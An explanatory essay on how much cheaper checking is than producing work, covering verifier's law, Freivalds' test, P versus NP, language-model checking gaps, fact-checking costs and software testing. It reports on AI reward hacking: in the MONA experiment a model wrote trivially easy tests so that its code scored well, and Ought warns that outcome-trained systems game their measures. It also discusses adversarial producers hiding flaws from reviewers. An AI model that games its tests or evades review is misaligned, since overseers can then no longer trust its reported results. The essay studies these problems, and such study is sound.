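# How much cheaper checking is than producing work, in engineering and in research

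## What does it mean for work to be cheaper to check than to produce?

Checking a piece of work can take far less effort than producing it, about as much, or far more. A Sudoku may take an hour to solve but only a minute or two to check. Confirming a surprising claim about nutrition can take other scientists years. Computer scientists have studied this difference since the 1970s, and it now matters in practice because AI systems produce code, proofs and analyses faster than people can read them.

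The producer is the person or AI system that makes a result, and the checker is the person, program or AI system that decides whether to accept it. The checking ratio is the effort of checking a result divided by the effort of producing it. A ratio of 0.01 means that checking takes a hundredth of the effort of producing, and a ratio above 1 means that it takes more. A false acceptance happens when the checker passes a wrong result, and a false rejection when it refuses a right one. The checking ratio means little without the rates of both errors, because accepting everything takes no effort.

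*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives an example of how measuring only time can hide errors. Two analysts get the same AI draft of a one-page brief, with figures from three companies' filings, a job that takes ninety minutes by hand. One compares the draft with the filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other reads the draft, accepts it and finishes in six minutes, but sends the two wrong figures to whoever uses the brief. Lijo proposes calculating how long an error would have to take to fix to cancel the time saved. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets three more errors through in every hundred tasks, it saves time overall only when an error takes less than 600 minutes to fix (18 divided by 0.03).

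### Wei's examples and "verifier's law"

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei sorts tasks by how much work they take to check compared with doing them. Solving a Sudoku means trying many digits, while checking a full grid only means looking for repeats in each row, column and box. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do, because the obvious check is to add them again, and any shortcut still requires reading every digit, which is most of the work of adding. Other ideas take far more work to check than to propose. Wei's example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes a second to suggest but would take years to test on a general population.

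Wei also lists a website like Instagram, but this example is less convincing. Such a site takes a team of engineers years to build, and Wei says any layperson can quickly check it. A layperson can see that the photos load but not whether the site leaks passwords, so the quick check is only partial and would accept many faulty sites.

None of these examples comes with a measurement, but *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from a group at OpenAI, provides one for ordinary office work. It uses real tasks from professionals in 44 occupations. On a subset of 220 tasks, experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do the job and 109 minutes to review an AI model's version, a checking ratio of 0.27. In wages, the figures were $361 and $86, a ratio of 0.24. These numbers are rough because the experts reported their own working times, while software logged the review times. The reviews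 were also inconclusive, since experts grading the same work agreed with each other only 71% of the time, though some of the disagreement was about style and layout rather than error.

If an expert reviews everything, and checking takes about a quarter as long as doing the work, even instant production can't make the whole job more than about four times faster. Lijo puts the ceiling at 3.6 times for GPT-5, the strongest OpenAI model in the study. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated a much smaller gain. GPT-5 finished its version in about four and a half minutes, 90 times faster than the expert, but graders rated it better than the human version only 39% of the time. If the expert reviews the model's version once and does the job by hand in the other 61% of cases, the average job takes 4.5 minutes for the model, 109 for review and 246 for redoing the work. That is about 360 minutes, against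 404 without the model, or a speedup of 1.12 times. A better model's work would need redoing less often, which would bring the gain closer to the ceiling but wouldn't raise the ceiling.

People can lower a checking ratio by preparing for the check. Wei mentions answer keys for competition mathematics and test cases for programming problems. Somebody has to write the key or the tests, so the saving comes from using them on many solutions. Alternatively the producer can do extra work and supply a certificate, which is additional material, such as a proof, that makes a result quick to check. Cook, in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of large prime numbers. Proving that a number is prime can take a great deal of computation, but the computation can yield a certificate that anyone can verify quickly. Some optimization methods likewise yield a certificate that their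 answer is the best possible, so that a phone can confirm what a powerful machine found. Showing that a problem has no solution is usually harder, as Cook notes, because the checker has to know that the search missed nothing. (Whether every problem with quickly checkable answers also has a quick method of solution is the famous open question of P versus NP.)

Some results contain everything needed to check them. The newsletter post *Verification Is the Real Capability* (highlearningrate, July 2026) describes a counterexample that the AI model Fable helped find to the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 claim about polynomial maps. Mathematicians had failed to settle the conjecture for decades, but the counterexample fits in a tweet and two short calculations confirm it. One computes a determinant, and the other shows that the map sends different inputs to the same output.

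From such asymmetries Wei derives a prediction about AI, "verifier's law". The easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it, and AI will end up solving every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei breaks "easy to verify" into five properties:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- A checker needs only a few seconds per solution.
- Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
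- The verdict closely follows the real quality of the solution.
- The checker can rank solutions to the same problem, and not only pass or fail them.

Ease of checking affects training through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts, receives a score for each and shifts toward whatever scored well. When scores are fast and accurate, the model can make many useful adjustments. Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that generates candidate solutions, scores them and improves on the best. It suits problems like finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of side one, which has all five properties.

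Only two of the five, speed and the ability to check many solutions at once, concern the effort of checking. Agreement and accuracy matter just as much, because a model trained against a checker that takes little effort to run but accepts many wrong answers will learn to produce whatever the checker accepts. The evidence for the law is also weaker than it looks. Wei points out that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, but the people who build benchmarks pick tasks that are easy to mark, and Wei concedes that other kinds would struggle to become popular. The record therefore shows that AI does well on checkable tasks, but not how it does on the rest. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes a similar pattern in commerce, where the first widely adopted AI products were chat, images and short pieces of code, all of which a person can judge in seconds. This also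 fits the law, although the paper presents it as an observation, not a test.

### A worked example: Freivalds' test

In 1977 the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test for checking matrix multiplication that shows how a low checking ratio can arise. Suppose A and B are matrices, or grids of numbers, with n rows and n columns, and a producer supplies a matrix C and claims that it equals A times B. Computing the product by the schoolbook method takes n multiplications for each of its n² entries, or n³ in total, which is a billion when n = 1,000.

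Ji, Mascagni and Li (2017), in *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification*, set out the procedure:

1. Pick a random list r of n entries, each 0 or 1 with equal chance.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r and compare the two lists. If they differ, C is wrong.

Multiplying a grid by a list takes n² multiplications, and the test does this three times. For n = 1,000, that is 3 million multiplications, a checking ratio of 0.003.

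If C is right, the lists always match. If C is wrong, they match at most half the time. Let D be the difference between the true product and C. The lists match only if D times r is zero in every row. Since C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry, say in row j and column k. If the rest of r stays fixed, switching its k-th entry from 0 to 1 changes row j of D times r by a nonzero amount. At most one of those two values can therefore make row j zero, and the random choice picks that value only half the time.

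Repeating the test with fresh random lists halves the risk of passing a wrong answer. Twenty tests take 60 million multiplications, 6% of the number needed to compute the product, and pass a wrong answer with a probability of at most 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. The advantage of checking also grows with the size of the matrices, since one test takes 3/n as many multiplications as the schoolbook method. Faster methods for multiplying large matrices narrow the gap but don't close it.

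Freivalds' test depends on its randomness. A non-random check compares the row and column totals of C with the totals that A and B imply. Ji and colleagues give a small case where this check fails. The correct product has rows (5, 6) and (7, 6), and a memory fault swaps the columns to give (6, 5) and (6, 7). The rows still add up to 11 and 13 and the columns to 12 and 12, so repeating the check never exposes the error. Freivalds' test has four possible lists r for a grid this size. Two of them, (1, 0) and (0, 1), expose the swap, so if the first random draw misses it, another may catch it.

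Choosing the random numbers from a wider range makes a single test much stricter. In finite-field arithmetic, which has a fixed number of possible values, one test passes a wrong product with probability at most one divided by that number. *Maverick* (2026), which uses the test to verify AI model computations done on another machine, gives this bound. With a billion possible values, one test is stricter than twenty tests that use only 0s and 1s. But when the job is only to multiply a grid by a single list, the checker might as well redo the work. The job takes n² multiplications and Freivalds' test takes about as many, so the checking ratio is close to one.

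In exact arithmetic the test never rejects a right answer, but practical versions can, because computers round decimals and two routes to the same number may differ slightly. The checker therefore has to allow some tolerance, and loosening it reduces false rejections but lets more small errors through. An unreliable checker faces the same trade-off when choosing how many tests to run. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) works through a case in which a checker with a fixed amount of effort applies Freivalds' test to a matrix product from an AI model. Only five tests kept both risks within their limits. With four, the risk of passing a wrong product was too high, and with six or more, the risk of rejecting a right one was too high.

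### Engineering, research and chains of AI workers

Engineering here means building to a specification, a statement of what the result should be or do. ABET, an American accreditation body, similarly defines engineering design as devising something "to meet desired needs and specifications within constraints", as quoted in Kazarinoff's *What is Engineering?*. Research means finding out what is true. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, a guide to measuring spending on research and development, describes such work as creative, systematic, aimed at increasing the stock of knowledge, and uncertain in its outcome. A checker can compare engineering work with its specification but often has nothing comparable for research, because the right answer is what the research was supposed to find. The kind of work doesn't by itself determine how much easier checking is than producing, though, since the Jacobian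 counterexample was research and took minutes to check.

Many projects mix engineering and research. The OECD manual describes a new fighter bomber that has reached flight testing and may need up to ten more airframes before it works with the rest of an air defence system. Some of that work is experimental and some is routine, and the manual leaves the dividing line to "engineering judgement". Trials may then reveal problems that need new research. Similarly, a company may plan a software product around existing technology and discover that it needs research to make the parts work together. The manual counts the experimental development of new products as R&D, though much of that development is engineering in the sense used here.

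The checking ratio matters especially when results build on one another, and some safety researchers want to organise AI work that way. *The spectrum* (2022), from the nonprofit research group Ought, proposes splitting long tasks into short ones that make sense on their own, so that people can supervise the reasoning directly instead of rewarding a system for its final outcome. For tasks like predicting a vaccine's effects over decades, outcome data are expensive or impossible to get. Ought also warns that a system trained on outcomes will have an incentive to game the measures of those outcomes. In a chain of AI workers, each does one short task and the next builds on the result, so people can step in between tasks to judge the work. This only helps if someone can judge an intermediate result with a reasonable amount of effort. With a checking ratio of one, checking every step doubles the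 total work. With fewer checks, workers may build on an error for longer, so how often to check depends on weighing the extra work against that risk.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tests a training method based on a similar idea. Each step earns a reward for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be, but not for what happens later. In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, so it scored well even though its code did badly on separate, better tests. With the new method, it scored lower but wrote better code. One drawback is that an overseer won't reward a brilliant move that nobody understands, and Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of the time, whose risks they considered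 limited. They advise making each step the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately. They also assume, without measuring it, that evaluating a plan is easier than generating and executing one.

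## Is checking easier than producing in general?

Farquhar and colleagues assumed that evaluating a plan is easier than coming up with one. Many people share this assumption and often support it by appealing to P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. But the exact definitions of P and NP support a much narrower claim.

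### P and NP

P and NP are classes of yes-or-no problems. A problem is in P if some algorithm always answers it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as n² or n³. A problem is in NP if every input with the answer "yes" has a certificate of at most polynomial length that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. When the answer is "no", nothing a producer supplies will pass the check.

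An example comes from Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow. Does Facebook have 300 users who are all friends with one another? If someone supplies 300 names, the checker only has to look up 44,850 pairs. Finding the names is far harder. Even a network of a million users has more than 10¹¹⁸⁵ groups of 300, and Fortnow writes that nobody knows a significantly faster method than trying them all. (In the formal problem, the size of the group is part of the input. With the size fixed at 300, trying every group takes about n³⁰⁰ steps, which counts as polynomial but is hopeless in practice.)

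The definition of NP requires certificates only for "yes" answers. If the network has no such group, there may be no quick way to show it. Another open question is whether "no" answers to NP problems always have short certificates too.

Every problem in P is also in NP, because the checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem from scratch. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P. If not, some problems with quick checks can't be solved quickly. The conjecture that P ≠ NP therefore concerns only problems that have quick checks, and it doesn't imply that results in general are easy to check.

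An answer to the formal question can also have little bearing on practical difficulty. Fortnow points out that P might equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, or that P might differ from NP while existing software handles the cases people care about. A recent result on the SAT problem is an extreme example. SAT asks whether some choice of true and false for each variable makes a logical formula true. Checking one choice is quick, but n variables allow 2ⁿ choices. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held, roughly, that the hardest formulas need a number of steps that grows exponentially with n. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted it with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm still tries every choice on any formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, so it saves no work on any formula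 that a computer could store.

P versus NP remains open. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, report that most computer scientists believe P ≠ NP. The theorist Scott Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP, a counterpart of P ≠ NP for formulas built from addition and multiplication, and Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, raised his confidence to 96%. A day later, Basu and Sabin report, he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far". Fortnow also believes that P ≠ NP but expects no proof in this lifetime, "by man or machine".

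AI already does some of what people once hoped to get from P = NP. If P equalled NP, an algorithm could efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow observes that AI models now find proofs of important theorems without relying on P = NP. For those theorems, this narrows the gap in difficulty between finding a proof and checking it, whether or not P equals NP.

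### An easy task with an impossible check

AI safety researchers have debated a counterexample to the idea that checking is generally easier than producing. It is trivial to write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually finishes, such as one that prints a single word. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can check, for every program, whether it halts.

Suppose such an algorithm existed. A programmer could use it to build a program D, which takes the text of any program and determines whether that program halts when given its own text. D then runs forever if the program would halt, and halts if it would run forever. Given its own text, D would halt if and only if it didn't halt. This is a contradiction, so the algorithm can't exist.

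The example rules out a general law that checking is easier, but it compares tasks of different scope. The producer can choose one convenient program, while the checker must be able to judge any program. Checking is also trivial if the only program to judge is the one that prints one word, because a program without loops or calls to itself always halts. If the producer instead has to list every halting program up to a given length, producing is as impossible as checking.

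In practice, a checker can also refuse work whose correctness is unclear. Suppose the producer submits a program that looks for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture and stops when it finds one. Deciding whether this program halts means settling the conjecture. A checker who just wants a program that halts can send it back and ask for a simpler one, or for a proof that it halts. For a program with a loop, the proof might identify a whole number that gets smaller on every pass and can't fall below zero.

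Checking is often hard only because the producer has withheld information. Anyone with the right software can generate two large primes and multiply them. Given only the product, a checker has to decide whether it has exactly two prime factors, and no published method does this quickly for very large numbers on ordinary computers. If the producer also supplies the two primes, the checker only has to multiply them and test that each is prime.

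Many websites refuse work that is hard to check. For example, most sites don't let users post HTML, the language of web pages, because harmful code is hard to spot in it. They accept a simpler format such as Markdown instead, which is easier to check but gives users less control over layout.

Refusing work that is hard to check works well when a task has many acceptable answers, because the producer can choose one that is easier to check. Engineering tasks are often like this, since many designs can meet the same specification. But a research question may have only one right answer, and the evidence for it may be long or obscure. A checker who refuses everything unclear will then reject some correct answers, and asking again won't help if no clearer version exists.

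### Claims of existence and claims about all cases

Optimists about checking also argue that a flaw can be hard to find but easy to confirm. An expert may have to search a large program for a long time to find a security hole, but once someone describes the hole, others can confirm it by carrying out the attack. People could therefore leave the search to AI systems and judge only the flaws those systems report. One participant in the debate looked at entries from a contest for innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehave, and found that even laypeople could quickly recognise the tricks once someone pointed them out.

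Confirming that a program has a flaw is very different from confirming that it has none. A single example is enough to show a flaw, but no single example can show that there are none, because that claim covers every possible input.

| Claim of existence | What confirms it | Opposite claim, about all cases | What could confirm that |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network contains 300 mutual friends | The 300 names | No 300 users are all friends | No short certificate known in general |
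| Some input makes the program leak a password | The input | No input does | A proof about the program's code |
| A smaller number above 1 divides N | The divisor | N is prime | A primality certificate |

Claims about all cases can sometimes be checked, as the primality certificate shows. If there is a proof, a person or a computer program can check it line by line. Without one, the checker knows only that a search found no counterexample, and that evidence is only as reliable as the search.

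Passing a review can be much weaker evidence that a program is sound if the producer has already screened it with the same reviewer. Suppose half of all submitted programs contain a serious flaw, and an AI reviewer catches 90% of the flawed ones. Out of 100 programs, the reviewer will pass 50 sound ones and 5 flawed ones, so a program that passes has a 9% chance of being flawed. Now suppose the producer can run the same reviewer in private and submits a flawed program only after it has passed. If half of the submitted programs are still flawed, all 100 will pass, and a program that passes has a 50% chance of being flawed.

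Claims about all cases are much harder to check when the producer is an adversary, because the checker has to cover every place where a single flaw could be hidden. Random checks sometimes solve this problem. Freivalds' test, for example, works even against a producer who knows the method, as long as the checker draws the random list after receiving the answer. Random tests don't give this protection for most software, because a flaw may affect only a tiny share of the possible inputs. If a program misbehaves only when one 64-bit number takes one particular value, a million random tests have about one chance in 20 trillion of triggering the flaw. Testing alone is therefore weak evidence that a program has no deliberate flaws.

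Pessimists add that the lack of known examples of flaws nobody can recognise is weak evidence that they are rare, because people would mostly fail to notice them. Optimists reply that difficulty comes in degrees, so researchers can look for flaws that take an hour to confirm after someone has pointed them out, then for flaws that take ten hours or a hundred. They can also try to construct such flaws themselves. This is a good reply for software, where a successful attack proves that the flaw exists. It is weaker for something like a long-term economic plan, because a critic may correctly predict that the plan will do harm in twenty years but have no way to demonstrate this in advance.

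The optimists also appeal to everyday experience. Reviewing a paper takes less work than writing it, and investigators often uncover a fraud with a small fraction of the effort it took to commit. But reviewers miss errors and investigators miss frauds, so although checking takes less effort in these examples, we don't know how often it passes bad work. The examples are also a biased sample, because people prefer to delegate work they can judge. The evidence for Wei's "verifier's law" has the same weakness.

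Whether an imperfect check makes delegation worthwhile depends on how much damage a missed error does. Optimists accept that checks miss things but argue that a meaningful chance of catching bad work is usually enough. A moderate chance of being caught may deter a fraudster who fears prison. A moderate chance of catching a flawed component does much less for a team that builds a hundred further programs on it, because a single miss affects all of them.

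### Measuring the difference in language models

General arguments about checking don't establish whether today's AI systems are better at checking than at producing. Researchers use the term "generation-verification gap" for the difference in success rates between the two. The checking ratio measures effort instead, so a model may judge answers more accurately than it gives them even if both take the same amount of computation.

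*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of gap between producing and checking. The computational gap appears in problems like those in NP, where finding a solution takes more work than testing it. The aesthetic gap concerns quality, as when a person recognises great prose but can't write it. The study measures the factual gap, in which a model fails to answer "What is the capital of France?" but correctly says yes to "Is Paris the capital of France?"

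Their definition starts with G, the probability that a model gives the right answer to an open question. For checking, suppose that a user proposes answers and that a fraction a of them are wrong. The model's checking score V is its overall chance of a correct verdict:

V = (1 − a) × (chance of accepting a right answer) + a × (chance of rejecting a wrong one)

A model that can't tell correct work from incorrect work can still score well at checking by always giving the more common verdict. Davidson and colleagues therefore subtract that strategy's score, the larger of a and 1 − a, from the model's score to measure the useful part of its checking.

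Their results for OpenAI's GPT 5.4 on basketball scores from around 2013 show why the subtraction matters. When asked for the score of a game, the model was right 50% of the time. It accepted a correct score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If half of the proposed scores are wrong, V is 0.84, which is 0.34 better than always saying yes. But if only one in ten is wrong, V is 0.81, which is 0.09 worse than always saying yes, so someone whose information is that reliable would do better to accept every score than to use the checker.

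Davidson and colleagues also imagine two people who disagree about a score, one of whom is right. If each asks GPT 5.4 to confirm their own version, the model accepts only the right one in 70% of cases and only the wrong one in 2.4%. In the remaining cases, more than a quarter of the total, it accepts both or rejects both, which leaves the dispute unresolved.

A variant of the definition covers a model that checks its own answers. The fraction of wrong answers is then 1 − G, and the gap is V − G. For the basketball scores, the gap is again 0.34 if the model catches its own mistakes as often as it catches the wrong scores in the experiment. That assumption may be optimistic, because the model has already rated its own mistakes as plausible. The variant also leaves out the subtraction for blind strategies, so a model that never answers correctly and rejects everything has the largest possible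 gap, 1, even though it has no right answer to select. A large gap therefore helps with self-improvement only if the model sometimes produces a right answer.

### When the gap appears and disappears

To find out where the factual gap comes from, Davidson and colleagues taught models made-up facts, such as that an invented medicine cures an invented disease. They wrote 25 facts in each of six categories, with ten differently worded training sentences per fact, and trained eight open models from four families on these sentences alone. They then tested whether the models could answer open questions, accept correct statements and reject false ones.

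All the models learned to check a fact before they could produce it. For a while, a model could reliably recognise the right cure but almost never name it. With more training, both abilities usually approached their maximum and the gap closed, though Phi-4 Mini, one of the smallest models, kept a gap throughout. Developers usually follow a model's progress by watching a number called the training loss, but it fell steadily the whole time, so it couldn't be used to tell when the gap opened or closed.

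The gap can also come back. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the original facts collapsed, while their ability to check them declined more slowly and levelled off higher. Larger models and those trained longer on the original facts kept more of their ability to check.

In a further experiment, the researchers replaced the answers in the training sentences with new ones, as if the facts had changed. The models then gave the new answers instead of the old ones, but when asked to check answers, they accepted both. The training sentences didn't include the fact that the old answers were now wrong, and real news often omits this too. A model in this state is bad at checking outdated claims, even though its own answers are up to date.

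Davidson and colleagues couldn't control what the leading commercial models had learned, so they used facts that differ in how much people write about them: closing prices of the S&P 500 share index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers, from 2002 to 2024. With very little coverage, the models could neither produce nor check a fact. With somewhat more, they could check but not produce it, and with a lot they could do both. The models reached this last stage for share prices from earlier years than for basketball scores, and never fully reached it for lottery numbers. This pattern matches the training experiments, but it can't prove that the cause is the same, because nobody outside the companies knows what the models were trained on.

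Longer reasoning did not meaningfully change the accuracy of answering or checking. Smaller versions of the commercial models had larger gaps, and as checkers they lost more of their ability to reject wrong statements than to accept right ones. This makes using a small checker a poor way to save money, because it leads to false acceptances.

Adding a second company's model as a checker helps less than it would if the two models' errors were independent. On questions about share prices, OpenAI's and Google's models each answered more than 90% correctly, but they failed on the same questions more than twice as often as independent errors would predict. If each model erred on 10% of questions, both would err on 1% if their errors were independent, and on 2% at twice that rate.

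These experiments cover single facts that a model remembers without looking anything up. They show that a model can be better at checking such facts than at producing them. The advantage depends on what the model has learned, and it can disappear when the model doesn't know the facts or knows them fully. The experiments don't show how well the same model would check a long argument or a new experimental result.

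### The cost of fact-checking an AI article

Checking often means looking things up, which costs money. *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the cost of generating misinformation with the cost of fact-checking it. Seven AI models wrote false or misleading news articles on 60 topics, including health, politics and finance. In half of the tasks the model made up an article, and in the other half it distorted a true one. An AI agent based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 then checked the articles with web searches.

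An article from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost an average of 1.38 US cents to generate and 17.89 cents to check, a checking ratio of 13. Other models gave very different ratios:

| Model that wrote the article | Generating (cents) | Checking (cents) | Checking ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.34 | 15.48 | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.38 | 17.89 | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.24 | 16.87 | 13.6 |
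| Qwen3.5-Flash | 0.14 | 20.67 | 147 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 0.13 | 21.60 | 169 |

The ratio of checking cost to generation cost varies mainly because the models have different prices. The most expensive article cost about 33 times as much to generate as the cheapest, while the cost of checking differed by a factor of only 1.4. If the price of a Sonnet article fell to 0.13 cents and nothing else changed, its ratio would rise from 13 to about 138, although checking it would be no harder. If a human writer charged $50 for the same article, the ratio would be about 0.004. A ratio of money costs therefore applies only to a particular producer and checker at particular prices.

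The ratio also depends on the checker's prices. About two-thirds of the checking cost was for web searches, which Huang and colleagues priced at 2.5 cents each. Without the searches, checking a Sonnet article cost 6.39 cents, 4.6 times as much as generating it. A cheaper search service or checking model would lower the ratio, though a cheaper model might also miss more errors.

The figures leave out some of the costs of both generation and checking. Huang and colleagues counted only articles that the models delivered, so the generation cost excludes refused and failed attempts. The checking cost excludes human work. The agent could search only the public web, so it couldn't settle claims that depended on expert consultation or unpublished data. Reaching a reliable verdict on every article would cost more.

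Deliberate misinformation is particularly hard to check. An honest reporter has to find out what happened before writing, while a model that makes up an article skips that work and only has to generate the text. The reporter can also pass on documents and contacts that make checking easier, much as a mathematician can supply a certificate, but a fabricated article contains false leads. Huang and colleagues found that the made-up articles often combined real institutions, such as the US Federal Reserve, with invented people. One search may be enough to confirm that an expert exists, but showing that an expert doesn't exist requires ruling out every place where the name might appear.

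Distorted versions of true articles are also hard to check because they can keep most of the true claims. With one method of rewriting, the agent found support for 83% of the claims in the misleading articles, only about 14 percentage points less than in the originals. A checker who samples a few claims from such an article will probably find that they are true. If two of an article's ten claims are false, a checker who picks three at random has a 47% chance of seeing only true ones. Someone who commissions a program can refuse it and ask for a clearer version, but a producer of misinformation has no reason to send one.

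## How much does it cost to check software?

Anyone can run a program and see what it does, so programmers can leave much of the checking to a computer. Their basic tool is the unit test, a short piece of code that runs one small part of a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the right answer. Suppose a producer writes a function that gives the number of days in any month. A unit test might run it on February 2024 and fail if the result isn't 29.

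Running such a test costs almost nothing. If it takes a hundredth of a second on a computer that rents for five cents an hour, one dollar pays for about seven million runs. Writing the test costs far more: $5 if a programmer who earns $60 an hour spends five minutes on it. The expense pays off because programmers keep their tests and rerun them after every change, which also shows whether new code has broken old code.

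A test is only as reliable as the expected answer written into it. Years divisible by four are leap years, except for century years not divisible by 400, so 2000 was a leap year and 1900 wasn't. A function that calculates the number of days in February but ignores this exception still passes a test for 2024. A test for 1900 would expose the mistake, but a programmer who has never heard of the exception won't think to write it, or will enter 29 as the expected answer, so that the test passes the faulty function and fails a correct one.

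A test oracle is whatever supplies the right answers for a software test, and the difficulty of finding one is called the oracle problem. An oracle for a calendar function is easy to find because anyone can look up the answer. Finding one for a program that simulates a new aircraft wing is hard, because people write such a program to get results that nobody knows in advance.

Sometimes a test can check properties of the output without knowing the correct answer beforehand. For example, it can confirm that a sorting program's output is in order and contains the same items as the input. Such checks are often only partial. A test can easily confirm that the roads in a planned route connect and that the distances add up, but confirming that no shorter route exists takes more work.

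### How many tests are enough?

Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of the inputs it receives in use, and a tester tests the program on n of those inputs, chosen at random. The chance that all n tests pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if all n tests pass, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

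If the calendar function ignores the exception for century years, it gives the wrong length for February in 75 of the years from 1 to 10,000, a failure rate of 0.75%. A tester who tries February in 400 random years has a 95% chance of hitting at least one of those years, which fits the rule, since 3/400 is 0.75%.

Showing that a program fails less than once in a million inputs takes about three million tests without a failure. At a hundredth of a second each, the tests take a little over eight hours and cost 42 cents. But if a person needs one minute to work out the right answer for each test, that takes 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. Random testing on this scale is therefore practical only when software can automatically check whether each output is right.

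The rule also assumes that the test inputs resemble those in real use, and it applies only to the version tested. Even then, a low failure rate may not be low enough. A program that fails on one request in a million will fail a thousand times a day if it handles a billion requests a day.

### Life-critical software

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, argues that software that can kill people must be so reliable that testing it would take impractically long. A typical target for an aircraft's flight controls is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this takes three billion hours of operation without a failure, which is about 342,000 years for one copy of the system. Ten thousand copies running in parallel would still need 34 years, and the test would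 have to start again after any bug fix.

Butler and Finelli considered two ways around this. One uses reliability growth models, which predict the future failure rate from how the gaps between failures lengthen as programmers fix bugs. Butler and Finelli found that these models also need far too much testing to support a claim about such rare failures.

The other approach is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and take a majority vote of their outputs. Suppose each of three versions fails in one hour out of 100,000. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail in the same hour about three times in ten billion hours, which meets the target, and testing each version for 300,000 hours should be enough. In experiments, though, separately written versions failed together more often than chance would explain. If one in a thousand of a version's failures coincides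 with a failure of another version, the voting system misses the target by a factor of at least ten. Ruling out coincidences that rare takes about as much testing as the voting was supposed to save.

The same objection applies, perhaps more strongly, to versions written by AI systems, since Davidson and colleagues found that models from two companies often failed on the same questions. Aircraft software may still be safe, but the argument implies that nobody can establish the required failure rate by testing, so engineers have to rely on other evidence, such as strict development procedures or a mathematical proof about the code.

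### When an existing program supplies the answers

The oracle problem nearly disappears when a trusted program already does the job, because nobody has to work out the correct answers by hand. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a blog post from the company that makes the coding agent Devin, quotes such a task from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0. An AI agent has to write a faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The grading program compares the new code's answers with those of NetworkX on many kinds of network, including empty ones and ones with isolated points. It also checks that the new code is at least 5,000 times faster on a set of random networks.

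An existing program also made a much larger AI project possible. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic describes how 16 AI agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into processor instructions. The compiler was about 100,000 lines long and cost just under $20,000 to produce. At first the agents could work in parallel because a large collection of tests gave each of them a different failure to fix. But compiling the Linux operating system was effectively one enormous test, so every agent ran into the same bug and they overwrote one another's fixes.

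Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler. A script compiled most of the Linux files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the resulting system worked, the fault was in files outside the selection. If it didn't, the script could compile more of the files with GCC to narrow down the cause. Each agent could then look for different bugs in different files. Using GCC this way made it possible both to check the result and to locate the errors, which matters a great deal when many workers build on the same code.

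The finished compiler could build a working Linux for three types of processor, but the programs it produced ran more slowly than those GCC produced with all its optimisations switched off. New features and fixes often broke older ones. The method works only when someone has already built a program that does the same thing. It suits rewriting old software to make it faster or move it to another programming language. Any bugs in the old program also count as correct behaviour.

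### Faulty tests in SWE-bench

Most software has no such reference, and people write its tests. SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, gives some idea of how well these tests judge AI-written code. Each of its problems starts from a real bug report or feature request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The AI model is given the report or request and the code as it stood at the time, and has to write the change. Hidden tests from the original programmers' solution then check that the change works and that the rest of the program still works.

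In 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems, about 5,100 reviews in total, and kept the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The reviewers still missed many bad tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or the problem description in 82 of them (59.4%).

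In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. The task in one problem was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but the tests loaded a function called `get_annotation`, which the request didn't mention, so solutions that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the request. One request described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests also covered two other faults that the original programmers had fixed at the same time.

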